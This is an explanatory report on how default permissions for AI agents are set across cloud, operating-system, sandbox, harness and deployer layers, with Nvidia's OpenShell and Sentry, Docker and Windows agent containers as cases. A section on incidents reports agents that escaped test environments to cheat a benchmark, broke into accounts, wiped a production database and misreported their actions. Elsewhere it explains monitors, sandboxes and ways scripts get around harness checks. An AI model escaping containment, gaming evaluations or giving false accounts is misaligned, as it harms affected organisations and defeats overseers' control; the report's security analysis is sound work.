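# Who controls the default permissions of AI agents when a few companies supply the infrastructure

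## What default permissions are and which layers set them

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act on files, programs, accounts and networks. Its default permissions are what it may do when its deployer, the organisation or person who puts it to work, hasn't set any permissions. Software has had such defaults for decades. Before anyone changes the settings, an operating system has rules on which programs may read a file, and a phone has rules on whether a new app may use the camera. Defaults matter more for agents because one agent does many kinds of work, chooses its own steps, and often runs with nobody watching.

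The companies that supply the machines, operating systems and agent programs write most of these defaults. Depending on how carefully it is set, a default can protect or expose thousands of deployers who never think about it. A supplier might also set defaults that favour its own products, and a default that a whole market adopts might work as a rule that nobody voted for.

### One task through five layers

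Suppose a company gives an agent an ordinary job: install a software package, use it to produce a report, and email the report to a manager. The company runs the agent on a rented Google Cloud server, inside a Docker sandbox, and accepts the settings its suppliers suggest. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Docker is a company that makes tools for running software in isolation.

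The cloud provider sets the defaults for the lowest layer, which is the hardware and the network attached to it. The package needs only an ordinary outbound connection, which Google Cloud leaves open. For email, the default depends on the port. Mail servers use port 25 to deliver directly to one another, while ports 587 and 465 are for sending mail through a provider after a login. Google Cloud allows traffic on 587 and 465 but blocks port 25 to outside addresses for most customers, citing the risk of abuse. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has the same block, and its *How do I remove the restriction on port 25* gives spam as the reason.

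The next layer is the operating system. Its maker usually requires administrator rights to install software across the whole machine, but whoever prepares the system image can relax that, as Docker does. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, where it has administrator rights and can install packages freely. Docker can allow this because deleting the sandbox also deletes the virtual machine. Folders that the user shares from the real computer are an exception, because the agent can change or delete every file in them, including scripts that might later run outside the sandbox.

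The runtime sits above the operating system. It starts the sandbox and enforces its policy, the written list of what the sandbox allows and refuses. Nvidia's OpenShell is one runtime and Docker's is another. According to Docker's *Local policy*, a new user must choose among three sets of network rules, called Open, Balanced and Locked Down, with Balanced already highlighted. Balanced is default-deny, meaning that it refuses everything not expressly allowed. It makes exceptions for AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services, so the package arrives. Docker doesn't name mail servers among these categories, and the email is blocked until someone adds a rule.

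The fourth layer is the harness, the program around a model that gives it tools and controls when it asks a person for approval. Claude Code and Codex are examples. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness's maker sets the default permissions, which vary a good deal by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al.), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that command-line tools ask for confirmation before editing files or running commands, while browser agents tend to stop only for steps such as logins and payments. These prompts protect a deployer only to the extent that people read them before approving.

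The deployer's own settings form the top layer. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes the common arrangement of personal settings, project settings, and organisation-wide rules that no project can override. In the example the company has set nothing, so this layer adds no restriction. *ActPlane* (2026), a paper on enforcing agent policies in the operating system, notes that many deployers write rules in plain language, in files with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. These rules instruct the model, but they don't remove any permissions unless the deployer also configures a program to enforce them.

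### How the layers combine

An action goes ahead only if every layer lets it through. If P(x) stands for the set of actions that layer x permits, the agent's effective permission E is the intersection of all five sets:

E = P(hardware) ∩ P(OS) ∩ P(runtime) ∩ P(harness) ∩ P(deployer)

For the example, the sets look like this.

| Layer | Who writes the default | Install the package | Email through port 587 | Email through port 25 |
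|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and network | Google Cloud | yes | yes | no |
| Operating system | Docker, through its system image | yes | yes | yes |
| Runtime | Docker, through the Balanced preset | yes | no | no |
| Harness | the harness's maker | if a person approves | if a person approves | if a person approves |
| Deployer's settings | the company (nothing set) | yes | yes | yes |
| **Effective permission** | | **if a person approves** | **no** | **no** |

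Suppose the company now adds a Docker rule that allows connections to its mail provider on port 587. The "no" in the runtime row becomes a "yes", and the report goes out once a person approves. The same rule for port 25 has no effect, because Google Cloud still drops the connection at a lower layer. An action needs permission from every layer, so opening a port at a lower layer doesn't let the agent send email if the company's settings forbid it at a higher one.

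Every layer can in principle veto an action, but the lower layers enforce their vetoes more reliably. A harness can check only the request it receives, and a single tool call can run an arbitrary script, as *ActPlane* points out. A harness that refuses to use its email tool may still approve a script that sends email. Docker, by contrast, enforces its rules outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot change or bypass them, according to Docker's *AI governance*. Even the order of rules inside a harness is hard to get right. One of Joshi's 30 design decisions for harnesses is that refusals come first, and Joshi reports that Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, failed the matching check. The formula therefore needs the permissions that each layer actually enforces, which may be broader than the written ones.

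Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, give a formal version of the same idea. They divide a system into three scopes: a monitor that watches the agent, the agent itself, and a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads. For every entity e, such as a file or a network connection, they require that

P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

A downloaded script can then never do more than the agent that fetched it, and the agent can never do more than the monitor. If a developer gives the script a right that the agent lacks, ClawLess alerts the developer to the conflict, whereas a plain intersection silently discards the right. ClawLess finds such conflicts by running the configuration through a solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold together.

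Lu and colleagues also identify a risk that any list of single permissions misses. The agent in the example may read company files and send email. Each is harmless alone, but together they let it mail out a confidential document. A fixed policy can prevent that only by permanently forbidding one of the two. Under the rule Lu and colleagues propose, the agent loses the right to write to outbound connections once it has read a sensitive file. They present the design without measurements, and the rule would also stop the agent from sending the report if the report itself draws on a sensitive file.

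### Defaults that deployers can replace, extend or not touch

A default is binding to the extent that the deployer can't change it, and the defaults in Docker's sandboxes range from replaceable to fixed. The user can replace the network preset, for example, by clearing it with one command and picking another.

Other defaults merge with the deployer's rules. Docker's sandboxes can use "kits", bundles that bring the network rules a particular agent needs, and whoever writes the kit writes those rules. Within this one layer the allowances add up and the refusals subtract:

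P(runtime) = (all allow rules together) − (all deny rules together)

Docker also rents out sandboxes in the cloud, where the Open preset applies by default, according to Docker's *Network policies*. A cautious user who adds Balanced may be surprised that merging the two doesn't narrow access, because Open already allows every destination and Balanced only adds allowances. To narrow access, the user has to switch Open off. Docker therefore suggests a restrictive setting for sandboxes on a laptop but sets a permissive default for those in its cloud, where its network rules would allow the email that failed in the example.

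According to Docker's *Organization policies*, once an organisation enforces its own policy, developers' allow rules stop working but their deny rules still apply. Developers can therefore tighten the policy on their machines but not loosen it. Among the organisation's own policies, a single deny rule overrides any number of allow rules. For example, if a company-wide rule blocks a text-sharing site and the data team's rule allows it, the site stays blocked for that team.

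A locked default is one the deployer cannot change at all. Docker currently lists four blocks that no policy can lift:

- access to the host computer's files beyond the folders the user has shared and a common store of agent skills
- access to the Docker software that runs on the host
- direct network traffic between sandboxes
- direct external connections over ICMP, the protocol behind network tests such as "ping"

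Docker can change the locked rules, but the deployer cannot. An earlier version of Docker's *Default security posture* locked more of them, including the blocks on raw TCP connections (the general-purpose kind that email needs) and all UDP traffic. Docker has since made the TCP rule changeable and UDP available as an experimental option. Under the earlier version, no rule the company wrote could have let the agent reach a mail server on port 587.

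Whether a default can be changed also depends on the user's role. In Anthropic's Claude Code, "managed" settings override all others. An administrator can use them to disable the mode in which the agent skips permission prompts, as Anthropic suggests, and employees then cannot turn it back on.

### Why most deployers keep the default

Changing a default takes effort, and the supplier largely sets how much. Docker users type one command. AWS customers who want to unblock port 25 must fill in a form for each region, describing their purpose and how they will prevent unwanted email. AWS can take up to 48 hours to answer and may refuse. Customers may also not know that a default exists. Several who commented under AWS's instructions had spent days building a mail server before they discovered the block. Customers may also read a default as a recommendation. Docker places the cursor on Balanced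 and calls its list a good starting point for most workflows, which a busy developer can reasonably take as advice from people who know the product.

The best-measured case is web search. In *United States of America v. Google LLC* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely through contracts that made it the preset search engine in browsers and on phones. The court found that about half of all general search queries in the United States went through default access points covered by those contracts. Google paid more than $26 billion for such placements in 2021, nearly four times its other search-specific costs combined.

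Inertia explains only part of that half. The court itself called Google's search engine the best in the industry, so many of those users would have chosen it anyway. A critic writing for the International Center for Law & Economics argued that the court relied too much on academic literature about "default bias" and too little on actual market conditions. The payments are stronger evidence that defaults matter, since a company has little reason to spend $26 billion a year on a position that users would give it for free. PBS's *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case* reported that Mehta's September 2025 remedies ruling let the payments continue and ordered Google to share search data with rivals.

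It is unclear how far this applies to agents. Search users are consumers who gain little, if anything, from switching. A company with a security team has stronger reasons to inspect what its agents are allowed to do, and it has the staff to do so. Small firms and lone developers look more like search users.

### How few companies write the defaults

Sticky defaults matter most where a few suppliers set them. Staufer and colleagues, using data up to the end of 2025, found that only the frontier laboratories and Chinese developers ran their own models, and that most other agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Twenty of the 30 agents studied supported the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* called the dependence on so few models a significant concentration of platform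 power. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that reliance on a few models creates a single point of failure.

These figures need careful reading, because a company that supplies only the model does not set an agent's permissions, such as which files it may open. There is still a large overlap between model suppliers and harness makers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also make the harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which are all in the Index. The Index also leans towards big companies, because a developer's billion-dollar valuation is one way for an agent to qualify. It has much less information on the lower layers. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing for only nine of the 30 agents. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally offered guardrails as optional modules, so the deployer has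 to write the rules that a consumer product would include.

A default becomes de facto regulation when most of a market follows it because departing from it is too difficult, though no law requires it. Neither market concentration nor popularity is enough by itself. Docker's Balanced preset would not qualify even if every customer kept it, because any of them could drop it in a minute. The block on port 25 comes much closer. If AWS refuses to lift it for a customer, that customer can move to another provider, but Google Cloud has the same block, and in practice people who send mail from these clouds arrange their systems around it.

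Four questions help to place any default: who writes it, who can override it, who bears the harm when it is wrong, and where anyone can contest it. AWS both writes the port 25 default on its cloud and decides whether to override it. A needless block harms the customer, while a needless opening harms everyone who receives the spam. The question of harm is harder for agents, because a model company, a harness maker and a deployer may all have contributed to one bad action. The AI Agent Index concludes that no single entity bears clear responsibility across that chain.

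AWS customers can contest the block through the company's own request form. Customers whose requests were refused complain that AWS pointed them to Amazon SES, its own email service, and some accuse the company of keeping the port shut to sell that service. These complaints, posted under a help page, are weak evidence of motive. Google Cloud imposes the same block but recommends outside firms such as SendGrid and Mailgun, which suggests that preventing spam is reason enough for the rule. Still, AWS customers have no way to find out the company's motive, since AWS both decides their appeals and sells the alternative.

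## Nvidia's agent sandbox and the hardware that watches it

Nvidia works at two of the five layers. It makes the chips that most AI models run on, and within the past year it has added OpenShell, a runtime for agents, and Sentry, a monitoring system. OpenShell is free, and a deployer can rewrite its default policy or run it on another company's hardware. Sentry runs only on Nvidia's network chips, so it raises far more concern about control by one supplier.

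### How OpenShell runs an agent

OpenShell has a control program, the gateway, which creates sandboxes, stores their policies and holds their credentials. According to Nvidia's developer guide of June 2026, a user can start an agent such as Claude Code with one command, which sets off these steps:

1. The gateway has Docker, Kubernetes or a similar tool create a sandbox.
2. A program called the supervisor starts before the agent does and fetches the policy from the gateway.
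3. The supervisor limits the files and system functions available to the agent, drops administrator rights and launches the agent.
4. Whenever the agent, or a program it has started, tries to connect to the outside, a proxy (a checkpoint for network traffic) checks the address, the port and the program that is calling.
5. If a rule allows that combination, the connection goes through. Otherwise the proxy refuses it and logs the refusal.

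For some addresses, the proxy also decrypts the traffic and checks what kind of request it carries. In one of the guide's exercises, a policy gives a command-line program read-only access to GitHub, the code-hosting site. The program can fetch a page, but the proxy blocks it from posting a new issue.

OpenShell hides credentials from the agent, because an agent that can read a key can also leak it. The gateway stores the keys, and the supervisor adds them to approved requests on the way out. The agent can still misuse an account through requests that the policy allows. Calls to the AI model can work the same way. The agent sends them to a local address, and OpenShell forwards them to the model provider the organisation has chosen.

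One gateway can manage sandboxes on a laptop or across a large cluster of servers. If a sandbox fails to get an update from the gateway, its supervisor keeps the last configuration that worked.

The supervisor's location is less settled. The June guide put it inside every sandbox, but in October Nvidia (2026) described it as completely separate from the sandbox. The change matters for security because an agent that breaks out of its restrictions can more easily reach the program enforcing them if that program runs in the same container.

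The October description also lists a fourth component, the policy prover. An organisation sets a ceiling on what any of its agents may do, and the prover checks that a sandbox's policy stays under it:

P(sandbox) ⊆ P(ceiling)

ClawLess requires the same relation between a downloaded script and the agent that fetched it. Testing sample requests can't establish this relation, because the number of possible requests is practically unlimited, so the prover has to analyze the rules themselves. Not every policy language allows this analysis. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this as a reason for moving OpenShell to Cedar, an Amazon language in which a program can always determine whether one policy permits more than another.

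A check like this is most useful when an agent asks for more access in the middle of a task. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its chat program Slack so that users can approve or reject such requests. People approve things they haven't read, and a prover could catch an approval that exceeds the ceiling, but it can't determine whether the ceiling is sensible.

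A running sandbox can accept some changes but not others, as Nvidia's overview of OpenShell sets out.

| Part of the policy | What it limits | When a deployer can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | folders the agent can read or write | only by creating a new sandbox |
| Processes | the agent's user rights and the system functions it can call | only by creating a new sandbox |
| Network | addresses, and the programs that may contact them | at any time |
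| Model access | the provider that receives the agent's model calls | at any time |

The deployer can choose the file and process rules before the sandbox is created, so they aren't locked defaults in the sense used here. Nvidia describes them as locked at creation, and Linux doesn't let a process remove such restrictions once they apply to it, so an agent can't get them lifted even by tricking a person into approving something. Network rules stay adjustable so that a person can approve a new address without interrupting hours of work. This also makes them the part of the policy most exposed to a hasty decision.

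### What a deployer gets without writing a policy

A deployer who supplies no policy gets Nvidia's. In the version that NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* described in March 2026, the agent runs without administrator rights, can read the folders that hold system programs and settings, and can write only to its working folder and to temporary storage. The network rules are default-deny, with these exceptions:

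| Purpose | Programs that may connect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, error reports and usage data | Claude Code and Node, which runs JavaScript |
| Downloading code from GitHub, but not uploading it | Git |
| Reading from GitHub's programming interface (API) | Claude Code and GitHub's command-line tool |
| Models that Nvidia hosts | OpenCode and two general command-line programs |
| Installing Python packages | Python and its installers |
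| Updates and extensions for the code editors VS Code and Cursor | the editors' server programs and two download tools |

The address and the program must both match. Git, for instance, can't use the opening to Anthropic.

Suppose the company from the earlier example runs its job here with Claude Code. The package installs if it is a Python package, and the agent can write the report. The email fails because no rule covers a mail server. With OpenAI's Codex, the job never starts. The policy lists neither OpenAI's addresses nor the Codex program, so the proxy refuses every call Codex makes to its model.

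In its May 2026 compatibility table for OpenShell, Nvidia rated Claude Code as fully covered by the default policy, OpenCode as partly covered and Codex as not covered at all. Codex users had to write a complete policy first. The ratings were the same in March and in June, when the developer guide also listed GitHub's Copilot CLI as fully covered. A copy of the OpenShell README describes Codex as working out of the box, but the March policy supports the table. The ratings may have changed since June, because Nvidia released new versions of OpenShell in October and November.

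In March Nvidia (2026) also advertised that users could switch between coding agents without reconfiguring their infrastructure. That is true of the sandbox, which comes with all of these agents installed. But if a user had switched from Claude Code to Codex, Codex would have been unable to reach its model.

A rule that refuses everything not on a list can favor some vendors even if it sounds neutral, because someone has to write the list, and the products on it work at once while the others don't. Still, nothing here suggests an attempt to hurt Codex, and there is a good innocent explanation. Each agent needs its own addresses, every extra address is another way for data to leave, and a small team is likely to start with the agent it uses itself. The developer guide's first example is Claude Code. Nvidia doesn't make Claude Code, it sells chips to OpenAI, and the README describes an early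 product for a single developer.

The access granted to Nvidia's own hosted models is harder to attribute to chance, since the same policy leaves out OpenAI's. The advantage to Nvidia is small, because users still need an Nvidia account and can add any other provider. Docker's Balanced preset allows AI providers as a category, which treats vendors more evenly but also lets an agent send data to more destinations.

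The policy also permits more than it appears to. Claude Code may only read from GitHub's API, but the rule for Python packages lets Python programs reach the same API over connections that the proxy doesn't decrypt. Under the rules as written, a Python script with a valid key could therefore post to GitHub. *ActPlane* describes the same weakness in harnesses.

By default, OpenShell enforces file limits through a Linux feature called Landlock on a "best effort" basis, so a sandbox on an older version of Linux gets whatever protection that version supports. Deployers can require full protection instead, according to Nvidia's policy reference. If a policy file contains an invalid rule, OpenShell falls back to a restrictive policy. Nvidia thus prioritized compatibility on older systems but safety when a policy file is faulty, and most deployers will never learn that it made these choices.

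### The incidents behind Nvidia's safety platform

On 28 September 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell, running on Nvidia's Vera processors, with Sentry, running on a network chip called BlueField-4. Nvidia (2026) explained the launch by citing reports from several leading AI laboratories that agents had broken out of test environments, reached systems that should have been off limits and, in some cases, misreported what they did.

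The best-known case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. One of OpenAI's agents, looking for a way to cheat on a benchmark, escaped its test environment and broke into accounts on four services, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026). In a separate incident, a coding agent wiped a startup's production database and its backups in nine seconds.

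Nvidia executive Justin Boitano told reporters that the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if laboratories had used it during early evaluations. Nobody has tested that claim, and Nvidia had two interests in it, since it makes the platform and had agreed to buy Hugging Face. The claim is partly plausible, because a default-deny network would have refused any address that the test didn't need. But OpenAI's agent was already in an environment meant to contain it, and whether OpenShell would have contained it depends on how the agent got out. The lost database is a different kind of failure. A sandbox prevents it only if the policy blocks the agent's access to the database, and an agent assigned to work on a database usually needs that access.

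Nvidia had already drawn another lesson from the breach in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, arguing that defenders need open tools they can inspect and run themselves. When Hugging Face investigated the breach, closed AI tools blocked the analysis because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. The alliance was formed that July to develop and share open tools. Its more than 100 founding members included Microsoft, Amazon, Docker and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

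Mascellino reports that by September Anthropic was among the more than 100 organisations working with the safety platform. Microsoft was too, although it has its own execution containers for agents on Windows. "Working with" can mean anything from a trial to a finished product, so the number is a poor guide to how many agents run under Nvidia's rules.

### Why put the guard on a separate chip

BlueField-4 is a data processing unit, a network chip with its own processor and memory. In Nvidia's reference design, the agents run on a server with a Vera processor, and BlueField-4 sits on the only path from that server to the AI model. Sentry decrypts the traffic on this path and checks each request against a set of rules, as Nvidia (2026) explained in October. It also reads the server's memory from outside to check whether the server is running the software the operator approved. If an agent breaks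 the rules, Sentry can cut it off within milliseconds.

Nvidia's case for this arrangement is strong. A software sandbox usually runs on the same machine as the agent it contains, so an agent that takes over the machine may also take over the program that enforces the rules and the log of its actions. The operator would then depend on the agent's own account, and some agents in the recent incidents gave false accounts. Sentry keeps its rules and records on hardware that the agent doesn't run on, so it can keep working after the server is compromised.

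The chip's position adds to its power because an agent normally consults its model before each new step. A device on the only path to the model can therefore monitor the agent's work and stop it by closing that path. This works the same way whether the agent is malicious, confused or controlled by a hacker. It also doesn't rely on the laboratory that trained the model, which may be in a hurry to release it. Nvidia compares the idea to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page instead of trusting its author.

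TechSpot notes that Arm, a chip designer, has also argued that a separate processor keeps the controls independent of the system running the agent. Arm has a commercial interest in this argument because it licenses the processor technology in both Vera and BlueField, but that doesn't affect whether the engineering is sound.

The design has limits. A script that the agent has already started can keep running on the server after the agent loses its model. A harmful request that the rules permit looks like any other permitted request, and the AI models that Sentry uses to spot unusual behaviour will sometimes be wrong. Sentry also reads everything that passes between an agent and its model, which makes it a valuable target. The case for a guard outside the machine still holds, but the guard needs a well-written policy to enforce.

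### What works without Nvidia hardware

Nvidia uses the word "open" for the whole platform, though its parts differ a good deal.

| Part | Can others use or copy it? | Does it need Nvidia hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | yes, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence | no, unless the agent needs an Nvidia graphics chip |
| Reference design | yes, anyone can read and adapt it | as drawn, it uses Vera and BlueField-4 |
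| Sentry | its gateway builds on Envoy, an open-source proxy | yes, BlueField-4 |

OpenShell's installation requirements in the June guide include ordinary Linux and Mac computers but no Nvidia hardware. Nvidia has said that others can extend OpenShell to Arm and Intel platforms. A deployer without Nvidia equipment can therefore use the sandbox, supervisor, gateway and default policy, but not Sentry.

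Customers may also prefer Nvidia's processors for ordinary reasons such as speed. According to Nvidia, the cloud company CoreWeave found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading processor of the type that Intel and AMD make. But LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) said the reference design currently looked expensive and laborious to manage. For now, the hardware guard is likely to protect large operators, while small firms rely on OpenShell alone and its default policy.

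In November Nvidia gave up some formal control of OpenShell by donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Barkley (2026), writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, said that the organisations building OpenShell into their products would govern it and that hundreds of organisations had used it. OpenShell enters at the foundation's "Sandbox" stage, which CNCF (2026) reserves for experimental projects that few have tested in production.

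The value of the donation depends on who can approve changes. Google was more specific about this when it donated gVisor, its own sandbox software, a month earlier. In *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, Perot and Chen (2026) promised to add maintainers from outside Google within weeks and later to count votes by organisation, so that Google could no longer decide alone. A similar rule for OpenShell would give OpenAI, or any Codex user, a way to contest the default policy. Anyone can already copy the code and change the list, but most deployers will use the official version.

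The donation doesn't include Sentry. Sugue (2026), in *Nvidia donates OpenShell to CNCF as it backs agent scale*, sees the donation and the other software Nvidia released that day as a sign that the company is extending its influence from chips to the systems that run AI services. That fits a familiar strategy of giving away software that makes a company's hardware more attractive. The strategy is legal, and customers often gain from it. Competition law becomes relevant if they can no longer take the hardware or the software separately.

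### Whether the platform ties customers to Nvidia

Tying means using power over one product to make customers take another. American courts, following the Supreme Court's *Jefferson Parish* decision of 1984, generally look for four things:

- two separate products
- a condition that customers who want one must also take the other
- market power in the product that customers want
- an effect on a substantial amount of trade in the other product

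Similar tests apply to a dominant company under European Union law. It also matters there whether the tie shuts out rivals and whether it has an objective justification, which could be security.

Nvidia can't use OpenShell to force customers to buy its chips, because they can get OpenShell free and run it elsewhere. The more serious possibility is that Nvidia could use its obvious market power in AI chips to force customers to take BlueField and Sentry. But taking them is not a condition of buying the chips, since Mascellino reports that Sentry is an optional part of the platform.

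Nvidia's large integrated systems are a closer case. In the Vera Rubin POD, BlueField-4 already sits on each server's only path to the model, so whoever buys the system gets the chip. An authority would want to know whether customers can buy the same AI chips without BlueField on reasonable terms, and whether network chips from a rival such as AMD work equally well with them. Even if Nvidia imposed no condition, Sentry would become compulsory in practice if insurers and auditors began to insist on a guard in separate hardware and Sentry were the only convenient one.

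China's market regulator has taken this kind of worry seriously. The BlueField chip line came from Mellanox, an Israeli networking company that Nvidia bought in 2020 for about $7 billion. The regulator approved the purchase with conditions on sales in China. Nvidia could not force customers to buy its AI chips and Mellanox's networking equipment together, could not treat customers worse for buying them separately, and had to keep both working with rivals' products. Nvidia could ask the regulator to lift the conditions after six years, in April 2026.

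The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions and China's antimonopoly law, but did not publish details of the violation. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States. The conditions had also required Nvidia to keep supplying China, which American export controls made difficult. The finding is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia tied its products. That November the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

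All of this predates Sentry. Competition inquiries usually take years, so a ruling on a platform that Nvidia launched in September 2026 is unlikely soon, even if an authority has begun to look at it. On the published facts, the case for illegal tying is weak. It would be stronger if Nvidia stopped selling its chips without BlueField, or if OpenShell reserved important protections for Nvidia hardware.

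### The risk of a shared flaw

Concentration can cause harm even when a supplier doesn't abuse its position. In 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets programs running in containers, or isolated environments, use Nvidia's graphics chips. The flaw allowed a program to escape its container. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, observes that when one company's code sits under nearly every AI workload, such a flaw becomes a risk for the whole industry. That risk extends to OpenShell, whose README says that a sandbox using a graphics chip needs the same toolkit on the host machine.

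A simple calculation shows how sharing changes the risk. Suppose 100 deployers each build their own sandbox, and each sandbox has a 1% chance a year of a serious breach, independent of the others. On average one deployer suffers a breach each year:

100 × 0.01 = 1

If all 100 use the same sandbox with the same 1% chance, the average is still one a year, but all 100 are exposed together in one year out of 100 on average, and none in the other years. With separate sandboxes, the chance of all 100 being exposed in the same year is practically zero. Simultaneous breaches are harder to handle because every victim needs the same experts and the same repair in the same week.

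The calculation leaves out one advantage of shared software, which is that a sandbox maintained by specialists and inspected by many outsiders is probably safer than one a small firm builds alone. If the shared sandbox had a 0.2% chance of failure, the average would drop to one breach every five years, though a failure would still affect all 100 deployers at once. A single release can also improve everyone's defaults. Since version 0.1.6, released on 27 October 2026, the gateway does not start unless the deployer has set up authentication, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*. An example in the June guide ran the gateway without authentication, though only for connections from the same machine.

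Sentry is supposed to limit the damage when the software layer fails, and it should do so when the flaw is in OpenShell alone. It offers less protection against mistakes that both layers share, such as a policy that permits too much or a faulty update that Nvidia sends to both. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia helped found, recommends using security systems from several vendors to avoid single points of failure. A deployer who followed that advice could run OpenShell under another company's monitor, but would have to integrate the two without Nvidia's ready-made design.

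## Windows and the permissions it gives agents

On a Windows PC, OpenShell runs on containers that Microsoft makes, so Nvidia's policy depends on another company's operating system. Microsoft also makes its own Copilot agents, so it has a commercial interest in how much Windows lets other companies' agents do. It has changed Windows' permissions for agents several times since October 2025, mostly by requiring consent and tightening limits.

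### From off by default to asking first

Microsoft announced its first default permissions for agents together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a person's programs. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent stayed off until a user switched it on. It then worked under its own Windows account, in a workspace with its own desktop. A separate account lets Windows apply different rules to the agent than to the person, and makes it possible to tell afterwards whether the agent or the person deleted a file.

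In the same post, Microsoft promised that agents would get only what users explicitly allowed. But switching on Copilot Actions counted as permission to access folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, which hold most of what people keep on a PC. The feature needed further authorization only for data outside those folders.

Microsoft was more direct in the November version of its support page, which said that Windows "grants read and write access" to six personal folders (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos) "when the setting is enabled". Brink reproduced this wording in *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*. News coverage, including Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025), interpreted the feature as giving agents access to people's most-used folders.

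On 5 December, after Windows Latest had asked for a statement, Microsoft revised the page so that an agent needs the user's consent to open the folders. The user has three choices for each agent:

- "Allow always" opens the folders whenever the agent needs them.
- "Ask every time" brings up a prompt at each request.
- "Never allow" refuses every request, although the prompt itself offered only "Not now" at the time.

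TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* treated this as a clarification, but the software changed too. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the new controls are available only in preview build 26100.7344 and later. On earlier builds, users could keep agents out of the folders only by turning off the whole feature. Few people ran those builds, because Microsoft offered them only to volunteers who test Windows early.

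The choice covers all six folders or none, so someone who wants an agent to sort holiday photos must also let it read the tax returns in Documents. The same permission lets the agent read files from strangers, which usually land in Downloads. Microsoft warns on the same page that malicious text in a document can override an agent's instructions and make it leak data.

An agent can, without consent, open any folder that every account on the PC can open, and it can use any program installed for all users. Only an administrator can turn on the agent features, but doing so turns them on for everyone who uses the PC.

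### Containers for any developer's agent

In June 2026 Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which other developers can use to contain their own agents. The developer lists the files and network destinations a task needs, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's October post on the finished product, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the production server's settings. If it tries to change those settings because that seems the quickest way to finish, the container blocks the change. The agent doesn't control the list, so it can't grant itself more permissions.

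The same policy can map to different kinds of isolation, as Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) sets out.

| Isolation | What separates the agent from the user | Intended for | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | a restricted process within the user's own session | coding agents that must respond quickly | early preview |
| Session | a separate Windows account, with no access to the user's desktop, clipboard or keyboard | long-running work | early preview |
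| Small virtual machine | a separate system image, with isolation backed by hardware | sensitive data and untrusted code | planned |

A developer who picks process isolation doesn't fully control how strong it is. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, read the published code and found that it used the strongest of three methods that the computer supported. The strongest method passes the whole policy to Windows in a single call. The weakest edits the permissions on the user's real files and has to undo the edits afterwards. OpenShell makes a similar compromise on older versions of Linux.

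With session isolation, the agent's separate account can't see the user's files until someone shares them. The June code silently dropped any request to share an entire drive or the main Windows folder, because the permission would have spread to everything inside it. Holmwood could not determine what else the account may access, since that depends on a part of Windows that Microsoft had not yet released.

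In the notes published with the preview's code, Microsoft warned that some of the policies the preview generated were "overly permissive" and that nobody should treat any of them as a security boundary yet. It promised to correct the permissive ones before a wider release.

The containers became generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenShell and the open-source agent OpenClaw among the products that support them, with Anthropic's Claude Code to follow. Virtual machines were still a future option. It is less clear how far session isolation has progressed since June.

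Support for a container doesn't mean that an agent runs in one by default. Users of GitHub Copilot's June preview had to type a command to turn on the sandbox for each session, according to *mxc agent containment* (2026). The sandbox covered only the shell commands that Copilot ran, and other tools had separate controls. GitHub may have changed this since, but the maker of the harness still decides whether an agent runs in a container by default. If a developer doesn't use the containers, the agent runs like any other desktop program, with nearly all the rights of the person who started it.

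### Who can overrule whom

Users, developers and employers each control different parts of the arrangement.

| Permission | Starting point | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accounts and workspace | off | an administrator of the PC, or an employer |
| The six personal folders | Windows asks | the user, separately for each agent |
| Connectors, which link agents to programs and tools | only signed and contained ones | a developer testing software, or an employer |
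| A container's limits | whatever the agent's developer declared | the developer, and an employer if the agent is supported |

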